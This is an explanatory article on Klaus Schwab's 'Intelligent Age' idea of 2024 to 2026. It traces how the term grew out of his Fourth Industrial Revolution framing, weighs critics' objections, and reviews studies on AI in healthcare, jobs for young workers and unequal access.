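# Klaus Schwab's "Intelligent Age": his account of artificial intelligence in 2024–2025

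## Who Klaus Schwab is and how he came to speak of an Intelligent Age

Klaus Schwab, the German engineer and economist who founded the World Economic Forum, argues that the world is moving from the industrial age to an "Intelligent Age," in which artificial intelligence (AI) and the technologies it enables reshape the economy and society. He presented the idea to a large audience in February 2024 and was still lecturing on it in November 2026, more than a year and a half after he left the Forum.

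Schwab, born in Ravensburg in 1938, trained as a mechanical engineer at ETH Zurich. He holds doctorates in engineering and economics and a master's degree in public administration from Harvard, and he taught business policy at the University of Geneva from 1972 to 2003. His training and teaching were not in AI research. He came to the subject as a writer on management and, above all, as someone who had spent half a century bringing executives and ministers together.

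### The Forum and its vocabulary

In early 1971 Schwab brought 444 managers, academics and journalists to Davos, a Swiss mountain resort, for a management symposium with the motto "Let's meet the American challenge". He then set up a foundation to hold more such meetings, and in 1987 it took the name World Economic Forum.

Schwab gives a loftier reason for founding the Forum. In a 2026 lecture, quoted at length in The Sociable's *‘The intelligent age is replacing our cognitive capabilities with AI’* (2026), he said that he had read the economist Milton Friedman, who wanted companies to leave social matters to government, and had concluded that a company is "part of society". The Sociable is a technology news site openly hostile to Schwab, but the quotations are his. His view is known as stakeholder capitalism, the idea that a company should serve everyone it affects, including workers and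 society, as well as its shareholders. He had argued for it in a 1971 book on managing engineering firms, so the idea is as old as the Forum, even though the first meeting advertised something else. The Davos participants of 1973 adopted a code of conduct based on it.

The Forum is now based in Cologny, outside Geneva, and has more than 600 staff, according to its *Klaus Schwab* biography page. It holds the annual meeting in Davos each January, runs regional conferences, publishes reports and convenes working groups of companies and governments, but it cannot make rules for anyone. About 1,000 member companies, typically with a turnover above $5 billion, provide most of its money. In 2011 the top tier of membership cost $527,000 a year. The World Economic Forum's *Annual Report 2023-2024* (2024) counts 884 partnerships and nearly 3,000 attendees at Davos in January 2024. They came from more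 than 125 countries and included 350 heads of state, heads of government and ministers.

The chairman's choice of words matters more than it would in most organisations, because the theme of each annual meeting shapes the programme and gives the politicians and chief executives who speak there some reason to address it. Schwab had already launched one phrase this way. The World Economic Forum's *Shaping the Fourth Industrial Revolution to Benefit All* (2016) announced the release of his book on the "Fourth Industrial Revolution" on 15 January 2016, and that month's Davos meeting had "Mastering the Fourth Industrial Revolution" as its theme. He uses the phrase for a merging of physical, digital and biological technologies. The Forum was still using it in 2024, when its network of 18 Centres for the Fourth Industrial Revolution worked with governments on new technologies.

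Schwab used the term "Fourth Industrial Revolution" in the journal *Foreign Affairs* in 2015, although he has written that he coined it in 2016. Scientists working on a technology strategy for the German government had introduced the concept earlier. According to SARUA (2025), an association of southern African universities, people had also used the phrase "Intelligent Age" occasionally for three decades before Schwab gave it a new meaning. In both cases, he defined the term and brought it to a very large audience.

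### From Dubai to Davos and back

In February 2024, Schwab spoke at the World Governments Summit, a yearly gathering in Dubai that drew more than 25 heads of state and government that year. In his speech, "Civilizations of Tomorrow: Built to Fail or Rise?", he said that humankind had once moved from agricultural to industrial society and was now moving into "what I would call 'the intelligent age'". The Sociable's *WEF founder launches ‘Schwab Academy’ to guide humanity through the ‘Intelligent Age’* (2025) quotes the remark.

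Schwab had not yet settled on the term. In the World Governments Summit's account of 12 February, *World will be different in 10 years, we need ethical framework* (2024), he alternates between the new phrase and the Fourth Industrial Revolution. He also tried out a third label, "humanocracy", for a world that uses technology to bring out human potential and avoids both cold bureaucracy and technocracy. He advised the governments present to use technology to make the world more sustainable and humane, bring along people who fear the speed of change, and set ethical rules for AI.

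Seven months later the phrase had reached the Forum's official prose. In the chairman's statement that opens the annual report of 9 September 2024, addressed to the Forum's partners and staff, Schwab describes five "transformative shifts". The move from the industrial to the intelligent age comes first. The other four are:

- a conflict-ridden move from a world with one superpower to a world with several influential nations;
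- the need for a green economy, which climate change and environmental damage force on everyone;
- the ageing of populations, with large differences between regions;
- growing polarisation within societies, together with the rise of misinformation.

Schwab gives each shift about the same space and does not present the order as a ranking. AI is one item in his diagnosis, alongside power politics, climate, demography and the loss of a shared set of facts. He also still uses the older label, recommending the Forum later in the same statement for its "deep knowledge of the Fourth Industrial Revolution".

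He devoted an essay to the idea, *The Intelligent Age*, published on the World Economic Forum's website on 24 September 2024. He names three driving technologies: AI, quantum computing and blockchain, the shared-ledger technology behind cryptocurrencies. He asks societies to develop four kinds of understanding together, which he calls technological, social, environmental and geopolitical intelligence. He also briefly warns about displaced workers and calls for international rules. In Dubai in the winter he had spoken of the dawn of an era, but he now wrote that "we have already crossed the threshold". The essay closes by announcing "Collaboration for the Intelligent Age" as the theme of the next Davos meeting.

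Schwab's *A call for global cooperation in the Intelligent Age*, published in the TIME issue dated 27 January 2025, brought the term to general readers. By then, AI had become central to his account. He calls it the "linchpin" of the transformation and a general-purpose technology, meaning one that changes many industries, as steam power and electricity did. He now counts quantum computing and blockchain, which he had presented alongside AI in September, as intelligent technologies because AI enhances them.

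The Davos meeting ran from 20 to 24 January 2025, with close to 3,000 participants and around 500 sessions by the World Economic Forum's (2025) count. The programme had five strands, on growth, industry, people, the planet and trust, and only the industry strand had "Intelligent Age" in its name. Schwab opened the meeting on 21 January with an appeal for "constructive optimism", the World Economic Forum (2025) reported that day. He used this motto for the week to mean the belief that people can shape the future by taking practical action together.

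Few of the guests seem to have used the phrase "Intelligent Age". The Forum's opening and closing press releases quote several dozen speakers between them, and Schwab is the only one quoted using it. China's vice-premier, Ding Xuexiang, spoke about trade wars, and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, spoke about European growth. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, did discuss the technology, but he used the term "AI". A press office's selection of quotations is a rough measure, though it would probably favour the official theme. The phrase did spread somewhat further in writing. Within about two weeks, SARUA was trying to work out for its academic readers what the choice of words meant for universities.

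On 11 February 2025 Schwab spoke again at the World Governments Summit, before more than 30 heads of state and government. He had used the phrase "Intelligent Age" partway through a speech about civilisations a year earlier, and now it was in his title, "Governments in the Intelligent Age". According to the World Governments Summit's *Klaus Schwab outlines role of governments in adapting to ‘Intelligent Age’ transformation* (2025), he said that governments should build infrastructure, develop talent and explain the new technologies to anxious citizens, and that they have years to do this, whereas governments had generations to adapt to earlier revolutions. He praised his hosts, the United Arab Emirates, for appointing a minister for AI in 2017. He also said he was writing a book on the Intelligent Age and admitted that he did not understand every aspect of it, according to The Sociable's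 *Klaus Schwab is writing a book on the ‘Intelligent Age’* (2025).

Three of the six occasions in that year (the annual report, the website essay and the Davos theme) belonged to the World Economic Forum, which Schwab chaired. They are good evidence of what he thought but weak evidence that anyone else had adopted the term. His departure from the Forum would provide a better test of whether others had.

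### After the Forum

Schwab resigned as chairman and left the board of trustees on 21 April 2025. Anonymous whistleblowers had accused him of financial impropriety and of manipulating the Forum's research, which he denied. Two law firms investigated for the Forum and found no evidence of "material wrongdoing" by him or his wife. By August the Forum had two interim co-chairs, Larry Fink of the investment company BlackRock and André Hoffmann of the drug maker Roche.

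The next Davos meeting, in January 2026, had the theme "A Spirit of Dialogue". The Digital Watch Observatory's *Welcoming Remarks and Special Address* (2026) reproduces the transcript of the opening session. In it, the Forum's president, Børge Brende, speaks of "new technologies" as a source of growth. Fink says that "we're in the era of AI" and worries at some length about who will gain from it, a concern he shares with Schwab. He later pays tribute to Schwab's half-century of work but does not use the term "Intelligent Age".

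The Forum picks a new theme every year (in 2024 it was "Rebuilding Trust"), so a change of theme proves little. The Fourth Industrial Revolution was also the theme of only one meeting, but the term survived because the Forum had built centres around it. Schwab's own institution, rather than the Forum, keeps the newer term, "Intelligent Age", in use.

Schwab founded the Schwab Academy in Geneva in August 2025 and launched it publicly on 30 October. It publishes a series of his books and aims to turn them into courses and certificates for individuals, universities and companies. The first volume, *Thriving and Leading in the Intelligent Age* (Schwab Academy, 2025), was released on 29 October 2025 as a guide for people who run organisations. In the second, *Longevity and Retirement in the Intelligent Age*, Schwab argues that employers and communities waste the abilities of older people. The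 third, *Restoring Truth and Trust* (Schwab, 2026), covers polarisation and the loss of a shared reality. In September 2024, Schwab had listed ageing, polarisation and the coming of the Intelligent Age as three of five separate shifts. By 2026 he was treating ageing and polarisation as topics within the Intelligent Age, and the term had become a heading for most of what concerned him.

Two more books followed. *Universities, Professors, and Students in the Intelligent Age* was his latest in May 2026, according to the University of Johannesburg's *World Economic Forum founder Klaus Schwab to address AI*, and TIME's *Klaus Schwab* page credits him with *The Competitive Enterprise in the Intelligent Age*.

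The same page lists five essays since he left the Forum, and their subjects closely follow those of the books. "The End of Business as Usual" appeared on 30 October 2025, the day of the Academy's launch. "The Fragile Foundations of the Intelligent Age", on truth and trust, came out on 5 January 2026, nine days before the third volume. He wrote on retirement in March and on universities in April. The July essay is titled "Can Corporations Survive the Age of AI?", using the everyday phrase "Age of AI" instead of his own "Intelligent Age".

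After addressing heads of government in 2024 and early 2025, Schwab spoke at universities in 2026. On 29 May he gave a public lecture in South Africa. The University of Johannesburg's *World Economic Forum founder Klaus Schwab says universities must rethink education* (2026) reports that he told his hosts higher education was failing to keep pace with technology. In the autumn he returned to ETH Zurich, where he had trained as an engineer, and spoke with Stefano Brusoni, who teaches innovation management there, about universities, leadership and what the organisers called the "AI paradox". ETH Ambassadors' *Beyond the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2026), published on 19 November, is subtitled "A Roadmap for the Intelligent Age".

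## What Schwab says is new, and whether it is

Schwab has made the case for the Intelligent Age in short essays and speeches, and in none of them does he set it out from start to finish. Put together, the pieces form an argument with five steps:

1. AI has become a general-purpose technology.
2. It makes other technologies "intelligent".
3. It extends human thinking, as machines extended human muscle.
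4. The economy therefore comes to rest on knowledge and data.
5. The change takes years, where earlier transitions took generations.

### How the argument holds together

Schwab's comparison of AI with steam and electricity, in his January 2025 essay for TIME, is fair, but it doesn't on its own show that the industrial age is ending. In his own earlier history of technology, steam launched the first industrial revolution and electricity the second, and the industrial age continued through both. By that account, a new general-purpose technology is a reason to expect another industrial revolution.

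The claim about other technologies doesn't show that what Schwab describes is new. It fits biotechnology, where AI helps researchers search for drugs, but fits blockchain badly because blockchain runs on cryptography and doesn't need AI.

Schwab's case that AI is new rests mainly on a comparison with muscle. Steam engines and assembly lines took over physical effort but still needed people to do the thinking, so a machine that thinks would be different in kind. In the same essay, Schwab writes that AI is "empowering us beyond the limitations of our natural human cognition". The analogy is older than his essay. The World Economic Forum's *Deep Shift* (2015), a survey report, quotes the MIT economist Erik Brynjolfsson saying that computers do for mental power what the steam engine did for muscle power. Schwab has thanked Brynjolfsson for inspiring his ideas.

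Schwab also said in Dubai in February 2025 that the economy will be based on "knowledge, data, and intelligent insights", as The Sociable quotes him. In *The End of Business as Usual*, Schwab (2025) applies this to companies, saying that value now lies mainly in ideas, relationships, algorithms and the ability to learn fast, and less in physical assets. He went further in February 2026, when he said that AI and data now play the part that coal, oil and electricity once did, and that power belongs to "those who control algorithms", as reported in Republic World's *'Intelligence Replaces Energy as Primary Source Of Power'* (2026).

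This step is the weakest of the five. In 1973, the sociologist Daniel Bell described an economy built on knowledge, so such an economy can't by itself mark an age that begins in the 2020s. Intelligence hasn't replaced energy either, since AI consumes a great deal of electricity, as Schwab warned in his September 2024 essay for the World Economic Forum.

Schwab told Barden (2026), in the podcast *Der Große Neustart*, that people had three or four generations to adapt to industry. For the Intelligent Age they have "a maximum of maybe 10, possibly 15 years", according to StationLM's transcript. He had given the same 10 to 15 years in Dubai almost two years earlier, according to Saseendran (2024), in *Use technology to create humanocracy, Klaus Schwab tells leaders*. The estimate hadn't shrunk since then, which suggests that he means it loosely.

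Schwab is also inconsistent about when the new age began. In September 2024 he said the world had "already crossed the threshold", but four months later, in the Davos speech quoted in Rediff's *Collaboration Key to Intelligent Age*, he said it stood "at the brink". This doesn't refute his account, since a change this large has no sharp beginning, but it makes the forecast hard to test because nobody can say when the 10 or 15 years end.

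### The four intelligences and "humanocracy"

Schwab lists four intelligences in his September 2024 essay. He barely defines technological intelligence, which seems to mean competence with the new tools. Environmental intelligence means making sure the Intelligent Age reduces damage to the climate and natural resources instead of adding to it. Social intelligence means understanding how technology affects society and steering it towards inclusion. Geopolitical intelligence means understanding how technology affects the balance of power and encouraging states to collaborate.

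Most of these definitions include the outcome Schwab wants. For example, a government that understood the power politics of AI perfectly but chose to compete would not meet his definition of geopolitical intelligence. The list therefore works better as a set of goals than as things to learn.

In his 2024 Dubai speech, Schwab called the society that would result a "humanocracy". Saseendran reports that he pictured personalised education, healthcare that predicts illness, an economy of creative entrepreneurs on digital platforms, and workplaces where automation leaves people free for creative work and for each other. Leaders would have to be technicians, philosophers and humanists at once. According to the World Governments Summit, he also expects technology to go from being a tool to being a partner in shaping the world. The management writers Gary Hamel and Michele Zanini had already used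 the word "humanocracy" as the title of a 2020 book. Although the term suggests a form of government, Schwab does not say who would rule. He names no institution and no way of settling disputes, and he mostly tells governments what to aim for.

### Does AI outperform humans in healthcare?

Most of Schwab's claims are too broad to check, but one in his September 2024 essay can be checked. He wrote that in healthcare "AI-driven systems are outperforming humans for the benefit of patients", but cited no study. Two large studies appeared in 2026. One supports the claim that AI outperforms humans, and the other supports the claim that patients benefit.

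Gommers and colleagues published the full results of a Swedish randomised trial of breast screening in about 106,000 women in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Radiologists working with AI read the scans in one group, and two radiologists without AI read them in the other. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers that were found between screenings, which matter most for judging whether patients benefit, were 12% less common with AI, but that difference was not statistically significant. The trial shows that AI can improve real screening, but not that it outperforms humans, because radiologists worked in both groups.

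Microsoft's study, published in *Science* in October 2026, did compare AI with doctors. Its system, MAI-DxO, and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests before making a diagnosis. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%. No real patients were involved, so the study can't show that AI improved anyone's care.

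Schwab's claim went beyond his evidence in 2024, but newer evidence comes much closer to supporting it. It would now be fair to say that AI beats generalist doctors at diagnosing written cases and helps radiologists find more cancers in practice.

### What carried over from 2016

Schwab had already announced a transformation "unlike anything humankind has experienced before" in *The Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2016). The table compares that book with his later statements.

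| | Fourth Industrial Revolution (2016) | Intelligent Age (2024–2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of change | One more industrial revolution, after those of steam, electricity and computing | A new age that follows the whole industrial age |
| Lead technology | A merging of physical, digital and biological technologies, with AI as one of many | AI, with a changing list of companions |
| Speed | Exponential, where earlier revolutions were linear | Exponential; 10 to 15 years against three or four generations |
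| Risks | Inequality, dominant platforms, surveillance, weak institutions, popular backlash | Displaced workers, inequality, misinformation, energy use, rivalry between states |
| Remedies | Shared understanding, a positive common story, new institutions, cooperation among all stakeholders | The four intelligences, lifelong learning, international rules, cooperation among all stakeholders |

The bottom three rows differ mainly in emphasis. Even the arguments that sound most specific to the Intelligent Age are in the older book. It says that "enhanced cognitive power" now augments human production, as mechanical power once did. It also argues that value has moved away from physical assets, and gives better evidence for this than the later essays do. In 1990 the three biggest companies in Detroit had revenues of $250 billion, a market value of $36 billion and 1.2 million employees. In 2014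 the three biggest in Silicon Valley had about the same revenues, a market value of $1.09 trillion and 137,000 employees.

In his Dubai speech of February 2024, Schwab again described the merging of physical, digital and biological technologies, and again used a list of four. The book lists four intelligences, which are contextual (mind), emotional (heart), inspired (soul) and physical (body). These are personal qualities for leaders, including habits such as sleep and exercise, whereas the 2024 set applies to whole societies.

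The place of AI did change. It is the only technology that Schwab mentions every time. In Dubai in February 2024 he named it alongside robotics, quantum computing and 3D printing. By September the list was AI, quantum computing and blockchain, with a paragraph on the metaverse, a name for shared virtual worlds. The World Governments Summit lists cryptocurrencies among the drivers he named in February 2025. *Universities Must Reinvent Themselves for the Intelligent Age* (Schwab, 2026) mentions only AI and quantum computing. His argument would lose little without the other technologies.

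He told Barden why he had changed the name. His editors wanted a new edition of the 2016 book, and he wondered whether to call it "the fifth industrial revolution" or "fourth industrial revolution plus". He decided that "industrial" gave "the wrong framework", because the new age has less to do with the physical world and more to do with thinking. He also admitted that he had underestimated AI and said that ChatGPT had brought "a completely new dimension".

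### How the 2016 forecasts turned out

The older book reprints dated predictions from *Deep Shift*, which allow a check on this kind of forecasting. In March 2015 one of the Forum's expert councils asked executives and specialists in information technology when each of 21 "tipping points" would arrive, and received 816 responses. The published percentages give the share of respondents who expected each event by 2025. Penguin's page for *The Fourth Industrial Revolution* dropped the percentages and advertised several of the events as things "we will see".

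The respondents' forecasts for driverless cars and blockchain were both wrong. About 78% expected driverless cars to make up a tenth of all cars on US roads by 2025, but at the end of that year the robotaxi fleets numbered a few thousand, in a country with more than 280 million vehicles. About 58% expected blockchain to hold a tenth of the world's gross domestic product, but all cryptocurrencies together were worth less than 4% of a year's world output at their peak in 2025.

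Respondents gave the lowest odds, 45%, to the first AI joining a corporate board of directors, but this has happened, at least formally. International Holding Company, an Abu Dhabi conglomerate, appointed an AI system as a non-voting board observer in 2024, and Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund gave one a vote on its board in 2025. Both organizations may have been seeking publicity.

Schwab told Barden that the technologies in his book's appendix had developed faster than he foresaw. That is wrong for cars and blockchain, but his admission about AI is much more accurate. The survey's missed predictions are also relevant to his timeframe of 10 to 15 years, since a technology can work well long before it is widely used.

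### Is it an old idea with a new name?

Scholars were accusing Schwab of overstating his revolutions before he proposed the Intelligent Age. Jeremy Rifkin, an American social theorist who had written a book on the third industrial revolution, objected to the fourth as soon as it was announced in January 2016. He argued that digital technology turns pictures, machines and genes into information, so the merging Schwab described was a continuation of the third revolution. He also argued that the speed of change was not evidence of a new revolution, because computing had been improving exponentially for decades.

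Ian Moll, of the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg, took the criticism further. In *The Myth of the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2021), he uses the first industrial revolution as the standard. A true successor must bring a revolution in technology and also transform work and society, and he finds that the supposed fourth one fails this test. His 2022 article *The Fourth Industrial Revolution* treats the phrase as an ideology that serves elite interests, with Schwab as its chief author. *Why there is no technological revolution, let alone a ‘Fourth Industrial Revolution’* (2023) denies that there is even a revolution in technology.

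Two replies appeared in the same journal. *Defining the Fourth Industrial Revolution* objects that Moll ignored Schwab's definition, which rests on the merging of technologies. This is a weak objection, because Moll could grant that technologies are merging and still ask why that counts as a revolution. Marwala (2023) argues in *The Fourth Industrial Revolution has arrived* that the changes do amount to a revolution.

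The objection is stronger when applied to the Intelligent Age. Schwab declared a revolution that critics could not find, and eight years later he declared that an even bigger change had overtaken it. He makes the same claim about speed, uses the same muscle analogy and proposes the same remedies, and he says the new name came out of a discussion about a new edition.

Hostile commentators such as The Sociable call the Intelligent Age a rebranding of the Great Reset, the programme the Forum launched in 2020 to rebuild economies on stakeholder capitalism after the Covid-19 pandemic. Both recommend cooperation between governments, companies and everyone else affected. But Schwab has recommended this for nearly every problem he has written about since 1971, so sharing it doesn't make two of his ideas the same. The Great Reset was a policy plan, while the Intelligent Age is mainly a claim about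 technology, which could be true even if the plan was a bad one.

Progress in AI since 2024 has made part of that claim much more believable, most clearly in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, an analysis published on the forum LessWrong in December 2026, found that 32 of the field's 100 most-discussed open problems had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That was more than in the years from 1992 to 2025 combined. These results make Moll's denial of any technological revolution very hard to maintain. Mathematical proofs can't show whether his other tests, on work and society, have been met.

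None of this progress helps blockchain or the metaverse, and Schwab weakens his own claim to novelty by insisting that the Intelligent Age is "about far more than artificial intelligence", as The Sociable quotes him in October 2025. He describes a convergence of AI with biotechnology, quantum science and global connectivity, which is close to his 2016 definition of the Fourth Industrial Revolution. If that convergence defines the new age, the critics are right that he has renamed the old one. He would have something new to point to if AI defined it.

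Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, avoided the difficulty by basing his case for a new era on AI alone. His essay "The Intelligence Age" came out on 23 September 2024, one day before Schwab's. Altman expects a new era because deep learning, the method behind current AI, works and keeps improving as developers give it more computing power. He thought superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, might arrive within "a few thousand days". He fears a shortage of chips and energy, which would leave AI to the rich, while Schwab fears a lack of cooperation. Each man's diagnosis suits his business, since OpenAI needs data centres and Schwab spent his career convening meetings. But Altman's essay gives a mechanism and a rough date for a specific result, so readers can more easily check whether he was right.

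### From empowering thought to replacing it

Schwab's account of what AI does to thinking has changed more than any other part of his argument. In January 2025 he described AI as "empowering" human cognition. That October he wrote that companies could use it either to replace people or to elevate them. According to the February 2026 statement, machines once replaced muscles and now "challenge cognition". In Johannesburg in May 2026 he said that the Intelligent Age "is replacing our cognitive capabilities by algorithm", just as the industrial age had replaced physical activity with machines. The Sociable took this quotation from the livestream; the University of Johannesburg's report of the lecture omits it.

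The last version fits his analogy best, since steam engines did heavy work in people's place rather than making them stronger. But it does not fit easily with humanocracy, which was supposed to use "all our human potential". When machines took over heavy labour, people could move to mental work, and it is less clear what they would move to if machines took over that too. Schwab's answer to Barden was that people would have to define themselves by empathy, love and service to others, but he did not say who would pay them for it.

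## Jobs and unequal gains: Schwab's warnings and the evidence

Since 2024, Schwab has warned of harm to workers whose tasks machines take over, and to places and groups that get AI late or not at all.

### Two warnings

In his September 2024 essay for the World Economic Forum, Schwab wrote that automation "is set to displace millions of workers". He also expected new opportunities, and called for policies, education and safety nets to help people into new roles. He gave no date, list of occupations or explanation of how the jobs would be lost.

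Economists usually explain AI's effect on jobs by treating a job as a bundle of tasks. If AI takes over some of a bookkeeper's tasks, a firm needs fewer bookkeepers for the same work. But cheaper bookkeeping may lead customers to buy more of it, and the technology may create new tasks. The number of jobs grows or shrinks depending on whether these gains outweigh the losses. Schwab comes closest to describing a mechanism in his own essays when he remarks, in October 2025, that businesses "will replace people" if they pursue only efficiency. Competition may leave them little choice, because a company that keeps its staff while rivals cut theirs may have to charge more than they do.

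According to the World Governments Summit, Schwab said in Dubai in February 2025 that Forum research indicated 50% of jobs would be "directly or indirectly impacted" within five to ten years. The organisers didn't name the research. The Forum's main jobs forecast, published five weeks earlier, had a headline figure of 22%, which counted both jobs created and jobs destroyed.

"Impacted" can mean almost anything. AI affected the jobs of the radiologists in the Swedish screening trial, but they continued to read scans. If the word covers cases like theirs, 50% may even be too low, and a government can't use the figure to estimate how many people will need unemployment benefit.

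In his second warning, published in TIME in January 2025, Schwab wrote that some groups and regions were advancing rapidly with the newest applications while others risked being left behind, and that the divisions could deepen inequalities "for generations". He gave no figures here either. The implied mechanism is that early users produce more, then spend the proceeds on computing power and skills that put them further ahead. For the gap to last generations, something must also stop latecomers from catching up, and Schwab doesn't explain what. Late buyers of a technology often get a cheaper and better version. He weakened the warning himself in Johannesburg in May 2026, when The Sociable quotes him as saying that, with chatbots available, knowledge "is around us and is free of charge".

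The two warnings are also somewhat in tension, because AI can displace workers first in the regions that get it early. A poor country could still suffer both harms, for example if its call centres lost their foreign clients to AI systems that its own firms couldn't afford.

### How 78 million more jobs can leave people worse off

The World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs Report 2025* (2025) surveyed more than 1,000 large employers in 55 economies about what they expected up to 2030. It extrapolated from their answers to jobs worldwide and projected 170 million new jobs and 92 million displaced ones, a net gain of 78 million.

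In a town with 1,000 jobs, that would mean roughly 140 new jobs and just under 80 lost, a net gain of more than 60. But the biggest losses are among cashiers and secretaries, while many of the new jobs are in farming, construction, delivery, nursing and teaching. A 55-year-old secretary who loses her job won't necessarily be able to become a builder, and she may take a worse-paid job or find none. In the real world, the new job may also be on another continent. Population growth adds people who need work as well as jobs, so a higher total doesn't guarantee that a larger share of people are employed.

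The same employers expected 59 in every 100 workers to need training by 2030, and 11 of those 59 not to get it. The World Economic Forum put that untrained group at more than 120 million workers at medium-term risk of redundancy, about one and a half times the net gain in jobs.

These totals include the effects of ageing, trade conflict and the green economy as well as AI. The newest edition, the World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs Report 2027* (2026), published on 3 December 2026, gives AI's effect separately. Employers now expect 217 million new jobs and 128 million displaced ones by 2032, and AI accounts for only 0.4 million of the net gain of 89 million. According to the Chinese financial site CFi.CN's *WEF报告* (2026), AI's small net effect in the forecast comes from about 19 million jobs created and about 18 million displaced. The Forum's figures therefore support Schwab's "millions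 of workers" much better than they support any alarming reading of his 50%.

These are still only employers' expectations, and large companies are an odd group to ask about the world's farmworkers, many of whom work for themselves.

### What has happened to young workers

Payroll records are better evidence. Erik Brynjolfsson, whose muscle analogy Schwab borrowed, led the best-known study of them. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses data on millions of US workers from the payroll company ADP, up to June 2026. It compares young people in occupations where AI can do much of the work, such as software engineering and customer service, with young people in less exposed ones. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the exposed occupations was 19% below where it would have been had it kept pace with the others. The November 2025 version reported a relative decline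 of 16%.

They found no comparable gap among experienced workers and no economy-wide displacement. Companies mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing those they had. The declines were largest where people use AI mainly to replace human tasks, and employment was flat or rising where AI mainly helps the worker.

The gap persists when the researchers leave out technology firms or account for interest rates and remote work. But it shrinks when they account for education, and some of the divergence began before generative AI. The gap also looks larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. The researchers call their results descriptive and don't claim that AI caused the whole gap.

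Two other studies point to hiring. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak 2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, finds that unemployment has risen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, especially among young people. People in these occupations take longer to find new jobs, but they aren't leaving or losing jobs faster. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Tsyvinski 2026) studies 34.8 million US job postings and the use of AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks. It measures a firm's exposure by how closely its share price moved with weekly agent use. Firms one standard deviation more exposed had 2.11% lower growth in postings over the next six months, and the drop was concentrated in non-senior jobs. Share prices measure exposure only indirectly, but the measure agrees with what firms say about AI in their filings and earnings calls.

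Other researchers find little or no effect. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the US government's household survey to test whether summer 2026 was unusually bad for graduates aged 22 to 25. They compared that summer with the previous four years, and the graduates with older graduates and with young people without degrees. They also counted people who wanted a job but weren't searching. None of these comparisons showed a statistically significant rise in unemployment. In October, Yale's Budget Lab found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

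SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 1,250 US workers conducted the same summer. About 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, and about 9% said they had gained a promotion or advancement related to it. A survey like this misses the main effect in the payroll study because workers can't report losing jobs that companies never advertised.

The findings conflict less than they seem to. A graduate who can't get a programming job may take one in a shop, which lowers employment in programming without raising unemployment. And if AI began to slow hiring in 2023 or 2024, Fairlie and Wu's comparison years already include part of the effect. Together, the studies make it likely that some occupations in the United States have become harder to enter because of AI. So far, they don't show that AI has displaced millions of workers.

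### Who gains, and where

*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, matched records of how people use Anthropic's Claude with wages in 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. After 2023, real wage growth in the most exposed occupations fell by 6.7% relative to the rest, with no detectable effect on employment. The fall was 10.7% for the lowest-paid quarter, while top earners showed no significant change. The payroll study found almost the reverse, with changes in employment but not in base pay. The Apollo result is probably the weaker one, because low-paid workers had won unusually large rises after the pandemic, and the end of those rises could produce the same pattern.

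Microsoft estimates from data on its own products that 24.7% of working-age people in the richer "Global North" used generative AI in the second half of 2025, against 14.1% in the "Global South". Six months earlier, the figures were 22.9% and 13.1%. The gap grew by almost a percentage point, but the North's rate remained about 1.75 times the South's. Computing power is far more concentrated than use. Researchers at Oxford counted only 32 countries with specialised AI data centres in 2025.

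Schwab was therefore right that access is unequal, but a few years of data can't show whether the inequality will last for generations. Using AI may matter more than owning data centres, since a firm in Nairobi can rent a model that runs in Virginia if it can pay and has a reliable connection.

### Milder and harsher forecasts

Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate, made the best-known case for modest effects in 2024. He estimated that AI could profitably take over tasks worth about 4.6% of the economy within ten years, with an average cost saving of about 14%. Multiplying the two gives a productivity gain of less than 0.7% over the decade. The key figure is the 4.6%, which he based on studies of what models could do by 2023. Models can do far more now. If the share of tasks were four times as large, the gain would be about 2.6%. His other point, that firms adopt AI only where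 it is profitable, holds up better.

Some industry leaders also reject the fear of job losses. Fairlie and Wu quote Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips, calling talk of AI reducing jobs "complete nonsense". They also report that Sam Altman of OpenAI had expected AI to displace more jobs by now than it has.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted in May 2025 that AI could wipe out roughly half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. This is a much stronger claim than Schwab's 50%, because Amodei specified a group and a date and was talking about jobs disappearing. The payroll study gives his prediction some support, but it found a 19% gap for one age group, which is far less than half of all such jobs. Larry Fink, the Forum's interim co-chair, worried that the graduates of 2026 could face their highest unemployment in years, but Fairlie and Wu found no such spike.

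### Schwab's remedies

Schwab's main answer is education. In his essay of April 2026, he argues that nobody can rely for life on what they learned in a few years of study in early adulthood. He wants universities to let people return throughout their lives for short, "stackable" credentials, to set clear rules for using AI, to remove barriers between disciplines, and to open and close programmes without years of delay. In Johannesburg a month later, he said that education should be "mainly an education in capabilities and not so much in knowledge". This goes too far, since a student needs some knowledge to notice when a chatbot is wrong.

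He supports the case with a projection that nearly 40% of core job skills may need significant updating by 2030, and says that the half-life of knowledge is "shrinking dramatically". The projection matches the Forum's figure, but the Forum's series doesn't show skills changing faster. The share of skills that employers expected to change within five years fell from 57% in 2020 to 44% in 2023 and 39% in 2025, and is 40% in the newest edition.

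Short credentials would address a real obstacle, because roughly 85% of growing jobs require a credential or certificate, according to *Workforce in motion*, a report from the consultancy McKinsey (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026). The report estimates that about 11 million US workers in declining occupations may need to change jobs over the next decade, and that only about one in seven could do so with little or no retraining. But choosing what to retrain for is hard, because 44% of the roles most similar to a declining role are expected to decline too, according to the World Economic Forum.

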